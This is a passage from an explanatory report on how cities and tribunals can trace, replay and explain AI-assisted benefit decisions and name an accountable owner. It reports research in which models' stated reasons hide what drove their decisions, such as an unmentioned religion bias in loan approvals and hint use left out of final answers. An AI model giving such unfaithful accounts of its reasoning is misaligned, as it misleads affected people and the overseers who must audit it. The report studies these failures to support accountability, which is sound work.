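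Both gaps were fixable. After the assessment, the municipality began logging informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates the human evaluators had scored. This is good evidence for the record half of the owner-and-record rule, since each change made several questions easier to answer without making any model easier to understand.

The network also contained the steps needed to work out what would have changed a candidate's result. However, the municipality could not rerun the tool with a different answer, so it could not find this out in practice.

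The verdicts depend on whether the researchers found every route and listed the right questions. The method also does not assess whether a candidate would understand the answer.

### How to find out what would have changed the score

Suppose the tenant's tool scores claims from 0 to 100 and rates any claim at 60 or above as suspect. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that only two features of her claim affect the score: the sentence about her sister moving out and a rent figure she had rounded. The vendor runs four versions of the claim.

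| Mentions the sister's move | Rounded rent | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 | Not suspect |
| Yes | No | 50 | Not suspect |
| No | Yes | 40 | Not suspect |
| Yes | Yes | 75 | Suspect |

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have produced a different result. A program can look for one by editing the claim, running the tool and keeping the edits that bring the score below 60. Here it finds two. The tool wouldn't have flagged the claim if the tenant had left out the sentence about her sister, or if she had given her exact rent.

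Both explanations are true, but the one about rent is more useful to her because she can easily supply an exact figure, whereas leaving out her sister's move would hide something the city needs to know. Programs often look for the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit. Counting altered words might favour changing the rent figure, and another measure might favour removing the sentence about her sister.

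A feature-attribution explanation instead divides the score among the parts of the input. It starts from a reference claim, such as the version with neither feature, which scores 30. The tenant's claim scores 45 points more. If the vendor adds the sister's sentence first, the sentence accounts for 20 of those points and the rounded rent for 25. If the vendor adds the rounded rent first, the rent accounts for 10 and the sentence for 35. Averaging over the two orders gives 27.5 points to the sentence and 17.5 to the rent.

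These averages are called Shapley values, and the widely used method SHAP is based on them. Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Both produce what *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a simple model that predicts how the opaque one behaves around a particular input.

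The result depends on the reference. If most tenants round their rent, the vendor might reasonably compare her claim with one that has a rounded figure and no mention of a sister. That claim scores 40, so all 35 points of the difference are now attributed to the sentence about the sister. The rent figure therefore accounts for more than a third of the excess in one correct calculation and none of it in another. An owner could choose whichever is more convenient, so the tribunal has good reason to ask which reference the owner used and to see all the runs.

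A real language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a single rerun proves little. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore sample 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a piece of code and misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Such an investigation tests 5 to 15 edits and costs about one or two dollars, which a city could afford for every refusal a tenant disputes.

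Rewriting a sentence could also lower the score for reasons unrelated to its meaning, because models may respond to changes in spacing or punctuation that a person would hardly notice. The vendor should therefore try several wordings. Even a clean experiment leaves the reason question open, because it shows that the parameter names caused Gemma's mistake but not how they did so inside the model.

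### Can the model give its own reason?

The city could ask the language model why it rated the claim as suspect. Many models also write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call such text plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. They consider models' explanations of themselves highly plausible but question whether they are faithful. Asking for a reason can also change the answer, so the explained decision may differ from the one the tenant received.

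*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions much like the tenant's. Seven models from 2025 decided on loan applications, job candidates and university applicants. For each application, another model wrote two versions that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion. The researchers looked for attributes that consistently shifted decisions in one direction but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

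They found such attributes in all seven models, with shifts of about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 points more often when they belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other. An official who read only one of the two would have seen a plausible financial argument.

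The edited applications sometimes contained other differences, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes. The averages also can't show whether religion decided any particular application. To find that out, a lender would have to rerun that application with the religion changed.

Planting a hint in a question makes it easier to know what influenced a model's answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. According to an AI judge, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint as a factor in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Another method of classifying the same responses gave 82.6%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

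The gap between the reasoning and the final answer was larger. A rough keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing the information, though the difference may arise because final answers are shorter. Either way, an office that kept only the final answer would usually lose the evidence.

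Models also do poorly when asked what would have changed their answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues put this question to seven models about simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. They checked each proposed change by running the model again. On the income data, 97% of the proposed changes worked, but many were larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the proposed changes worked. A tenant who followed such advice might correct her claim and find that the tool still flagged it. The office can avoid this by testing the advice before passing it on.

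The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who asked whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. They tested 18 models on tasks such as judging from a patient's details whether he had heart disease. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

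gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain would be 25%, because the error rate would fall by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. This is a problem for the tenant because a misleading explanation reads much like a good one.

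Researchers also disagree about whether models know anything about themselves that other models can't work out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. The experiments differ too much to settle the disagreement. If Karvonen's result holds more widely, a model's account of its own decision is no more trustworthy than an outside model's guess.

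*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a stated reason is useful evidence for an audit even if it is a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the fact that may not match the real process. The argument is that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not the unseen process behind the decision. That holds for the city, which is the actor and has to defend its own reasons, but forwarding the model's text doesn't make it the city's reason. In the paper's experiments, further training and changes to the standing instructions altered the kinds of reasons that three small models gave, which is another reason for caution. A tribunal could use stored explanations to spot a problem with the vendor's instructions, but it would need reruns of the model to find out what drove the tenant's score.

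### Can researchers read the reason from inside the model?

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model from its internal numbers. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One answers questions about the activations, one describes them in ordinary language, and one breaks them into labelled features. An AI investigator had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of the tools.

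None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would alter and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. The tool that writes descriptions clearly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. In the tenant's case, such a tool might report that the model represented "fraud" while processing the sentence about her sister. That would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't show that the sentence raised her score.

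The same kinds of tools had worked better in earlier tests, where researchers had deliberately trained a hidden habit into a model. Such habits tend to show up as concepts unrelated to the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so finding it among the activations is unsurprising.

In the experiment, the investigator also couldn't alter the activations and see what happened. Doing so can provide evidence about internal causes, but a city renting a hosted model is unlikely to have the necessary access. For a single decision, current tools can suggest what to test, and reruns can often show which part of the input mattered, but neither reliably gives the full reason for the score.

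### What an honest owner should say

When the reason is unknown, the head of the benefits office should say so. She should not give the model's own explanation instead, because people often find such explanations persuasive even when the model is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than no explanation.

She can still tell the tenant a good deal. Using the figures from the example, she might write: "The tool gave your claim a score of 75, and we treat 60 or more as suspect. We removed the sentence about your sister and ran the claim 30 times. The score fell below 60 in 28 of those runs. It also usually fell below 60 when we entered your exact rent. We do not know why the tool reacts to these details. Our caseworker found nothing in your file that counts against your claim."

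The tribunal could check every sentence in this letter except the admission of ignorance. The letter also makes the refusal very hard to defend. Neither a sister moving out nor a rounded rent figure is a reason to deny housing benefit, so the owner should have someone decide the claim again without seeing the score.

She should also look for earlier refusals in which the claimant mentioned someone moving out or gave a rounded rent figure, and check whether those decisions were based on anything besides the score.

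## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

The head of the benefits office could write that letter only because her office had kept the tenant's claim, the score and the threshold, and could still run the tool. People use "reconstruct" for three different tasks, and how much a city needs to keep depends on the task.

Tracing a decision means establishing which text went into the tool, which model read it, what score came out and what the caseworker did next. Replaying it means running the same process again and getting the same output. Explaining it means saying why the process gave that output. An office can do one of these without the others. If the model company has withdrawn its model, the city can still trace the refusal from its files, but it can't replay it. If the model is still available, the vendor might replay the decision a hundred times and get a score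 of 75 each time without learning why the model gave that score.

A tribunal mostly needs a trace, because whether the refusal was lawful depends largely on what the city knew and did. Replay helps the tribunal check the record, since a stored score that nobody can reproduce might be mistaken or made up. Replay also matters for the experiments in the owner's letter, because running the claim 30 times without the sentence about the sister is evidence about the tenant's refusal only if the tool hasn't changed since it scored her.

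### What the tenant's record should contain

| What to keep | In the tenant's case | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The claim and attachments, exactly as the tool received them | City and vendor |
| Model and version | The precise version that replied, not only the product name | Model company |
| Prompt | The vendor's standing instructions to the model, together with the claim | Vendor |
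| Retrieved documents | Any benefit rules or earlier claims that the tool looked up and added to the prompt | Vendor |
| Settings | How much randomness the vendor allowed, and the number that started the random choices | Vendor and model company |
| Later processing | The model's full reply, and the formula that turned it into 75 | Vendor |
| Threshold | The figure of 60, who chose it and when | City |
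| Human actions | What the caseworker opened, what she decided, and the time of each step | City |
| Reasons for deployment | The business case, the test results, the contract and the approval | City |

Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing, according to *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov published in November 2026 by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Such a log would contain the tenant's claim and her score. If the vendor had rewritten the model's instructions the week before so that it treated any change of household as a warning sign, nobody could tell from the log. The European Union's AI Act includes logging duties for high-risk systems, but an office can log a great deal and still fail to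 record a change that affected the decision.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that most systems store a person's approval as a click or a log entry, which may not preserve the evidence the person reviewed. In the paper's design, the software cannot take an irreversible step, such as sending the refusal letter, until it finds a stored approval that matches the document, the version of the policy in force and the route the case took. The paper tests this design by reconstructing 271,035 traces from three public datasets, not by observing an office that uses it. Even a perfect record of this kind would establish only what the caseworker had in front of her. Timestamps help a little. If she opened the file at 10:42:05 and refused the claim at 10:42:20, the tribunal would have good reason to doubt that she read it.

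An engineer is most likely to leave out the last row of the table. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it by defining an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical facts to the people who own, approve or waive things. A waiver deserves its own entry. If the city's rules required a test on claims written through interpreters, and a manager let the tool go live without one, the tribunal would probably learn more from that entry than from the score.

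### Why the same claim can get a different score

The simplest reason a replay fails is that the model has changed. Companies update and replace the models they host, and *LAAF* notes that they also change safety layers and standing instructions after release. The system a regulator inspects may therefore not be the one running a week later.

Randomness can also make a decision hard to reconstruct. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favoring more likely ones. The vendor can turn off this randomness by always taking the most likely token, or it can store the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

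A stored seed can mislead a tribunal, though. Suppose 60 of every 100 seeds would have put the tenant's claim above the threshold and the other 40 would have cleared it. A replay with her seed gives 75 every time, which makes the score look firm even though the outcome depended heavily on chance. The tribunal should ask for runs with other seeds as well as the exact replay.

Outputs can also differ even when the model, settings and seed stay the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses whichever order of additions is fastest for a batch of that size.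 The tenant's score could therefore depend, in principle, on how many other people were using the server at that moment.

These differences are tiny, and they change a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. But every later token depends on the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then ran them again with the server handling several at once. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. Once one token differed, most of the tokens after it usually differed too.

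This effect has many more chances to appear when a tool has the model write a page of reasoning before giving a number than when it asks for the number alone. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of hosted models that found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task results obtainable from repeated runs under supposedly deterministic settings. A small change in the score would make no difference to most claimants, but it might decide the claim for someone who scored 61.

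### What exact replay costs

Engineers can remove the numerical effect. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab published versions of the basic operations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model but cut the amount of text the server could produce by about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later reduced the loss to about 34%. SGLang, its rival vLLM and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are among those that now offer related modes in production, according to *Vosti* (2026), which sets out a way to prove mathematically that a server's outputs are deterministic.

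Making one request reproducible can slow every request on the server. In a test by Gond and colleagues, eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second, but only about 415 when one of the eleven needed a reproducible answer. Their own method avoids this by producing text in the usual fast way and then rechecking it in blocks of fixed size. If the recheck disagrees, the software goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and only requests that ask for reproducibility are slowed by the extra work. *BlockLock* (2026) also makes a single chosen request reproducible, by fixing the size and shape of the batch in which the server handles it.

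Zhao and colleagues' approach suits large jobs. Their system reads each prompt alone and then generates the replies in batches padded to a constant size. It produced between 15% and 324% more text than the batch-independent method, but it does badly when only a few requests are active. An office that scored the day's claims overnight could use something like this at modest cost.

But the office can't wait until the tenant appeals to make a decision reproducible, because the original run has to have taken place under the controlled conditions. And Zhao and colleagues promise identical outputs only for the same model weights, settings, software and type of hardware, configured in the same way. A tribunal that heard the appeal eighteen months later would need all of these, and a company that hosts a model for thousands of customers has little reason to preserve them for one city. A city that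 wanted exact replay could use a model whose weights are public and keep its own copy.

For most refusals, a tribunal does not need to reproduce the result this precisely. If the same version of the tool flags the claim in 29 of 30 ordinary runs, the tribunal can be fairly confident that the recorded score is genuine, and it also learns how stable the score is.

### Recording the whole process

The city also needs records of its earlier decisions, such as buying the tool and setting the threshold. Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if it has useful records throughout, and they divide it into four stages:

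- Commissioning covers the definition of the problem, the impact assessment and the purchase.
- Model building runs from collecting data to testing.
- Decision-making includes deployment, daily use and the consequences of each decision.
- Investigation covers audits and the disclosure of records to outsiders.

At each stage, the organisation asks who may later have to answer, and to which forum, and chooses its records accordingly. It should also record what people do, because practice tends to drift from the manual. The city's procedure may require caseworkers to read the whole file before refusing a claim, and a tribunal that saw only the procedure would assume they had.

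Under English administrative law, a court could use such records without understanding the model. A public decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that reviewers can test this by looking at which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on and what information went into the decision. This works well for a model with a fixed list of inputs, but less well for the tenant's tool, which reads her whole claim. Nobody selected "has a sister who moved out" as a factor, and a record that her claim mentioned it doesn't establish that it counted against her. The city would also have to record the results of its experiments with altered claims.

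Gaps in a record can also lead a forum to blame the wrong party. If the vendor documents every test and the city documents nothing, the tribunal will find the vendor's mistakes and miss the city's.

Decision provenance, which Jatinder Singh, Cobbe and Chris Norval proposed in 2019, records how data moves between systems before and after a decision, instead of following the stages of a project. Suppose the tool compared the tenant's claim with the council-tax register, which still listed her sister at the address. A provenance record would link the score to the register and to whoever last updated it. It would also show whether the vendor later used the refusal as an example of a suspect claim when training a new version, which the city would need to know to correct the mistake fully.

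### Proof without disclosure

The vendor may refuse to show anyone its prompt or formula because it is a trade secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, offers a partial solution that uses two cryptographic tools.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Before it scores any claims, the vendor computes

c = H(r, k)

where r is its rule, k is a secret random number and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short digital fingerprint. It publishes c. Nobody can work out the rule from the fingerprint, and the random number stops outsiders from guessing likely rules and checking each one. But the vendor can't swap in a different rule later, because it would be practically impossible to find one that gave the same fingerprint.

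The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a claim x with a score y, the vendor proves that y = r(x) for the rule r inside the envelope. The tribunal then knows that the vendor fixed the rule beforehand and applied it to the tenant, even though the tribunal never sees the rule. Kroll and his colleagues called this property procedural regularity. It can also apply to random decisions. In a visa lottery, one of their examples, officials could commit to the random seed in advance so that they could not keep drawing until a favoured name came up.

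Later systems extend the method to machine learning. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *FunnelAudit* that cryptographic systems can now prove that someone ran an agreed audit on a committed model and committed data without revealing either. A vendor could use one to prove its error rate to the city. Such proofs take far more computing than running the model, so for a large language model it may be more efficient to give a trusted auditor access to rerun the audit.

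In the tenant's case, a proof of regularity would usefully exclude favouritism and later tampering, but it would not show whether the rule was any good. If the rule penalises people who mention a sister moving out, the proof establishes only that it penalises all of them. To judge the rule, the tribunal would still have to see it or test it.

### Tying an outcome to the owner of a control

Even a complete trace may not show whose choice determined the outcome. Suppose the city also ran an address check from another supplier, and either the check or the score was enough to mark a claim as suspect. If the tenant's claim failed both, the vendor and the other supplier can each truthfully say that the claim would still have been marked as suspect without their product.

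Li and colleagues deal with this problem in recommender systems, which choose what to show a user. Their audit begins with what they call an accountability contract. It fixes the disputed outcome, the controls that the forum may question, the owner of each control, the one change permitted to it and the later steps that the auditor must rerun. A control counts as responsible if there is some set of other controls for which two things hold:

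1. Changing only those other controls leaves the outcome as it was.
2. Changing the control in question as well reverses the outcome.

If the smallest such set has κ members, the control's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + κ). In the tenant's case, switching off the address check alone leaves her claim suspect, but switching off the score as well clears it. The score and the address check therefore each have a responsibility of 1/2, so neither control's owner can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

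In the researchers' example, nine methods each proposed up to 200 films for a viewer, a further step merged the lists and kept 200, and a ranking model displayed ten. *Mary Poppins* came 15th, so it was not shown. Switching off one of the nine methods made no difference. Switching off three others also left the film out, but when the auditors switched off the first method as well, the film rose to sixth. That method had never proposed *Mary Poppins*. It had kept the film out by supporting its competitors, and a record of which methods proposed which films would not have shown this.

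Such cases were common. Li and colleagues examined 258,809 outcomes from three sets of real user data. Changing one control at a time found at most 7.45% of the pairs of an outcome and a responsible control. They also found that small differences in the record matter. They compared versions of the merging step that disagreed in fewer than 2.4% of cases about whether the user saw an item. For items that both versions left out, between 21% and 54% of the methods identified as responsible under either version were identified under only one. An auditor who reconstructed the process slightly wrongly could therefore get the right outcome but name the wrong owner.

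The method is far from ready for use in a benefits tribunal. It needs exact replay, and the number of runs doubles with every added control, from 512 for nine controls to 1,024 for ten. The researchers had to assign the owners themselves because public data doesn't name any. For roughly 90% to 98% of the items that users did not see, no permitted change made a difference, so the audit identified no owner. That result depends on what the contract lists. If it left out the vendor's choice of training data, and that choice was the real cause, the audit would clear everyone. Li and colleagues say their verdicts concern technical causes and do not settle blame or liability.

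### When five organisations hold the evidence

The tenant's city has to answer for the refusal, but most of the records in the table above are held partly or wholly by others. Piernot sees this as the main weakness of the European approach: the law is getting better at identifying which organisation bears the duty, but that organisation often lacks the evidence it needs to explain the decision.

A small calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that five organisations each hold one necessary part of the record: the city, the vendor, the model company, the cloud company that runs the vendor's software and the supplier of the address check. Each keeps a usable record 95% of the time, and their failures are independent. The chance that the whole chain is complete is

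0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

So nearly a quarter of decisions have a gap somewhere in their records, although every organisation could fairly describe its record-keeping as good. The city could fully reconstruct about 215 of the 278 claims that the tool flagged in the earlier example. To make 95% of decisions fully reconstructable, each organisation would need complete records for about 99%.

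The failures may not be independent. The chain would be complete 95% of the time if all five lost their records in the same cases, but only 75% of the time if no two ever failed together. Even five good logs are of little use if people can't match them to each other, for example because the model company filed the request under a number that the city has never seen.

The city could require the vendor to return the model version, the full prompt, the settings and the raw reply with every score, and could then store these records itself under the tenant's case number. Cobbe and colleagues also recommend arrangements that let the buyer audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. A small city may not have the bargaining power to get such terms from a large model company, but the vendor can at least pass on whatever the model company gives it.

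### Privacy, cost and custody

A record detailed enough to reconstruct the refusal contains the tenant's income, her rent and her sister's movements. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could harm people if they leaked, and that police or those running surveillance programmes may take an interest in them. They recommend encryption, limits on access and a log of everyone who views the records. The city could also delete records once the time for appeals has passed. It cannot delete approved claims early, even though nobody appeals against an approval, if it wants to compare them with refusals and find out whether the tool treats some groups worse than others.

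Storage isn't a major obstacle if the office is selective about what it records. If the text of a claim, the prompt and the reply came to 50 kilobytes, 10,000 claims would take up half a gigabyte, which fits on a phone. Recording every number the model computed would be harder, as would keeping old models and the hardware to run them.

The party under scrutiny usually keeps the record, which makes the record harder to trust. In the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, branch managers were prosecuted using figures from the Post Office's own faulty accounting system. A tamper-evident log offers some protection. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change can be detected if an outsider holds a recent fingerprint to compare. The log won't show an event that nobody entered, and it doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole log.

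The American case Benavides v. Tesla shows what can happen when a company holds the main copy of the data. In April 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he looked away to find his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in The Washington Post (*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*) that almost immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. For years Tesla said it did not have the data. A member of its Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in the central database.

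In 2024 the plaintiffs retrieved the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and had a hacker examine a copy of its contents. Within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The judge found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

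In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing in part that the court should not have admitted the evidence about the data. The judge upheld the verdict (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026), and in November 2026 Tesla was asking a federal appeals court to overturn it (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

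The recovered data showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away and had planned a path through the place where the couple stood. The lawyers still disagreed about who was responsible. Tesla's lawyer said the data proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn the driver.

They could have that argument only because the police had kept the car's computer for five years. In the tenant's case, the city and its suppliers hold every copy of the record. On the day of the decision, the city could send the tribunal a fingerprint of each record, so that any later change could be detected. It could also store an encrypted copy with an outside body in case the original is deleted.

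## Who answers when many people and firms share in one decision?

Suppose the tribunal obtains every record from the city and its suppliers. It learns that a product manager at the vendor wrote the model's instructions, a procurement officer recommended the contract, a committee of councillors approved it, a team leader in the benefits office set the threshold at 60, and the caseworker followed the score. None of them intended to refuse an honest tenant, and each can truthfully say that the refusal also depended on the others.

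The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Like Bovens, he worried about blaming the official at the top for events she had little control over. He also objected that holding the whole organisation responsible treats the person who designed a harmful policy much like the person who typed it up. He preferred to ask what each individual contributed, and whether she had an excuse such as ignorance or compulsion.

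A tribunal with months to spare could question all of these people in that way, but one that hears several benefit appeals in a morning needs to know whom to summon. That is a large part of why naming an owner in advance is attractive.

### Four barriers to accountability

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make it easier to lose track of who is responsible. She used Joel Feinberg's idea that a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and was at fault in doing so. She described four barriers to finding the cause, recognising the fault or getting anyone to answer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with A. Feder Cooper and two other colleagues, revisits those barriers for machine learning.

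One barrier to accountability is the problem of "many hands", where many people contribute to the same outcome. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. The software contained errors, the engineers had left out hardware safeguards that earlier machines had, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. Machine learning involves even more people, because developers often combine data, software and a trained model from others.

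Another barrier is treating bugs as inevitable. If programmers expect all software to contain bugs, a harmful error can seem like bad luck even when careful testing would have caught it. Machine learning makes this excuse easier, since people expect a statistical model to be wrong some of the time. A vendor whose tool wrongly flags one honest claim in fifty can describe a wrongly flagged tenant as one of the expected errors. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* points to a partial remedy in research on robustness, which examines whether a model behaves as expected in ordinary and unusual conditions. This research requires developers to state their expectations precisely, so that others can recognise a failure to meet them.

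People also use the computer as a scapegoat. A caseworker who tells a tenant "the system flagged you" is telling the truth, but she leaves out what the office did.

Nissenbaum called the remaining barrier ownership without liability. Software companies claimed the rights of owners but used licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what their products did. A customer in the 1990s might accept such terms by opening a shrink-wrapped box, and the tenant's city might accept them by clicking a button. The city might then find that the vendor owns the tool, forbids anyone to inspect it and accepts no liability for the scores.

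Naming an owner removes some of these barriers, because the tribunal can question her without first working out who caused what. But *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* gives several reasons for designating someone as accountable, including wealth, an ability to explain and a position in a hierarchy. In the tenant's case, these reasons point to different parties. The model company has the most money, the vendor's engineers can best explain the tool, and the head of the benefits office has the position. If the city names her as the owner, it still has to find a source for the money and the explanations.

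### When nobody within reach can change the decision

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a writer and former bank analyst, describes a different failure, the accountability sink, in which nobody the affected person can reach is able to change the decision. For example, when an airline cancels a flight, passengers can complain to the gate attendant. She didn't cancel the flight and can't reinstate it, and the managers who could do something never hear the complaints.

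Davies gives the example of 440 squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right import papers. Staff of the airline KLM, following a government order to destroy the animals or send them back, put them through an industrial shredder. Whoever wrote the underlying rules had presumably not considered a shipment of live squirrels. Davies draws the general lesson that a person can answer for a decision only to the extent that she can change it.

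An accountability sink can exist even when everyone's contribution is clear. The tenant may know that a team leader set the threshold, but that doesn't help her if the helpline can't contact him and the caseworker can't override a "suspect" rating. Some sinks are useful, since nobody gains by bullying or bribing a caseworker who has no power to bend the rules. They become a problem when people also can't reach someone who does have that power.

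A simple test of the owner-and-record rule is whether the named owner can reverse a decision. If the head of the benefits office can apologise to the tenant but can't reverse the refusal, the city has named someone responsible without fixing the lack of accountability.

### The British regime for senior managers

Britain has tried named ownership on a large scale in its financial industry. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission on banking standards found that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Its 2013 report described an "accountability firewall" between them and the misconduct below them. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the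 Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce it.

A firm must divide its key areas among senior managers and seek the regulator's approval for each manager. Each manager has a formal statement of responsibilities that sets out what she answers for. Banks and other large firms also keep a map of how these statements fit together, which makes it easier to spot an area that no manager answers for.

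The statement matters most when something goes wrong. Under what the law calls the duty of responsibility, a regulator can act against a senior manager if it shows that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- she was responsible for the area where this happened; and
- she didn't take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in her position to prevent it.

Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this requirement before the regime began. The regulator must therefore prove that a manager did not take reasonable steps, so gaps in the firm's records may protect the manager. The original plan would have given managers a strong personal reason to keep good records.

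Separate conduct rules also require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for is under effective control and complies with regulatory requirements.

### How often the regulators have punished individuals

The regulators have published few penalties against senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley over a misleading letter Barclays had sent the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, but cut his fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million. Both cases concerned Staley's own conduct, so they are little guide to what happens to a manager when a system in her area fails.

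Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The move locked many of them out of their accounts, and TSB took until December to return to normal service. A sister company, SABIS, had built the platform and relied on dozens of subcontractors. In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling, because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised this outsourcing properly. In particular, he had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready.

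The PRA asked what Abarca knew about the supplier, what the supplier had told him and whether he had tested it, and didn't need to show that he should have understood the platform's code. The same questions would work for a language model. Many firms had contributed to the failure, but the PRA could still identify one person whose job was to check on them.

The case also shows the limits of holding one named person responsible. Abarca's fine was about 0.17% of the £48.65 million that the FCA and PRA had fined TSB a few months earlier. A fine on one executive can't replace the penalty on the firm, and no one outside TSB's group of companies could have recovered customers' losses from him. The PRA relied on a conduct rule, so the case did not test the duty of responsibility.

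The small number of fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators find such cases hard to prove. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But firms have reasons to tell their regulator this, and the survey couldn't compare them with similar firms outside the regime.

### Which manager owns an AI system?

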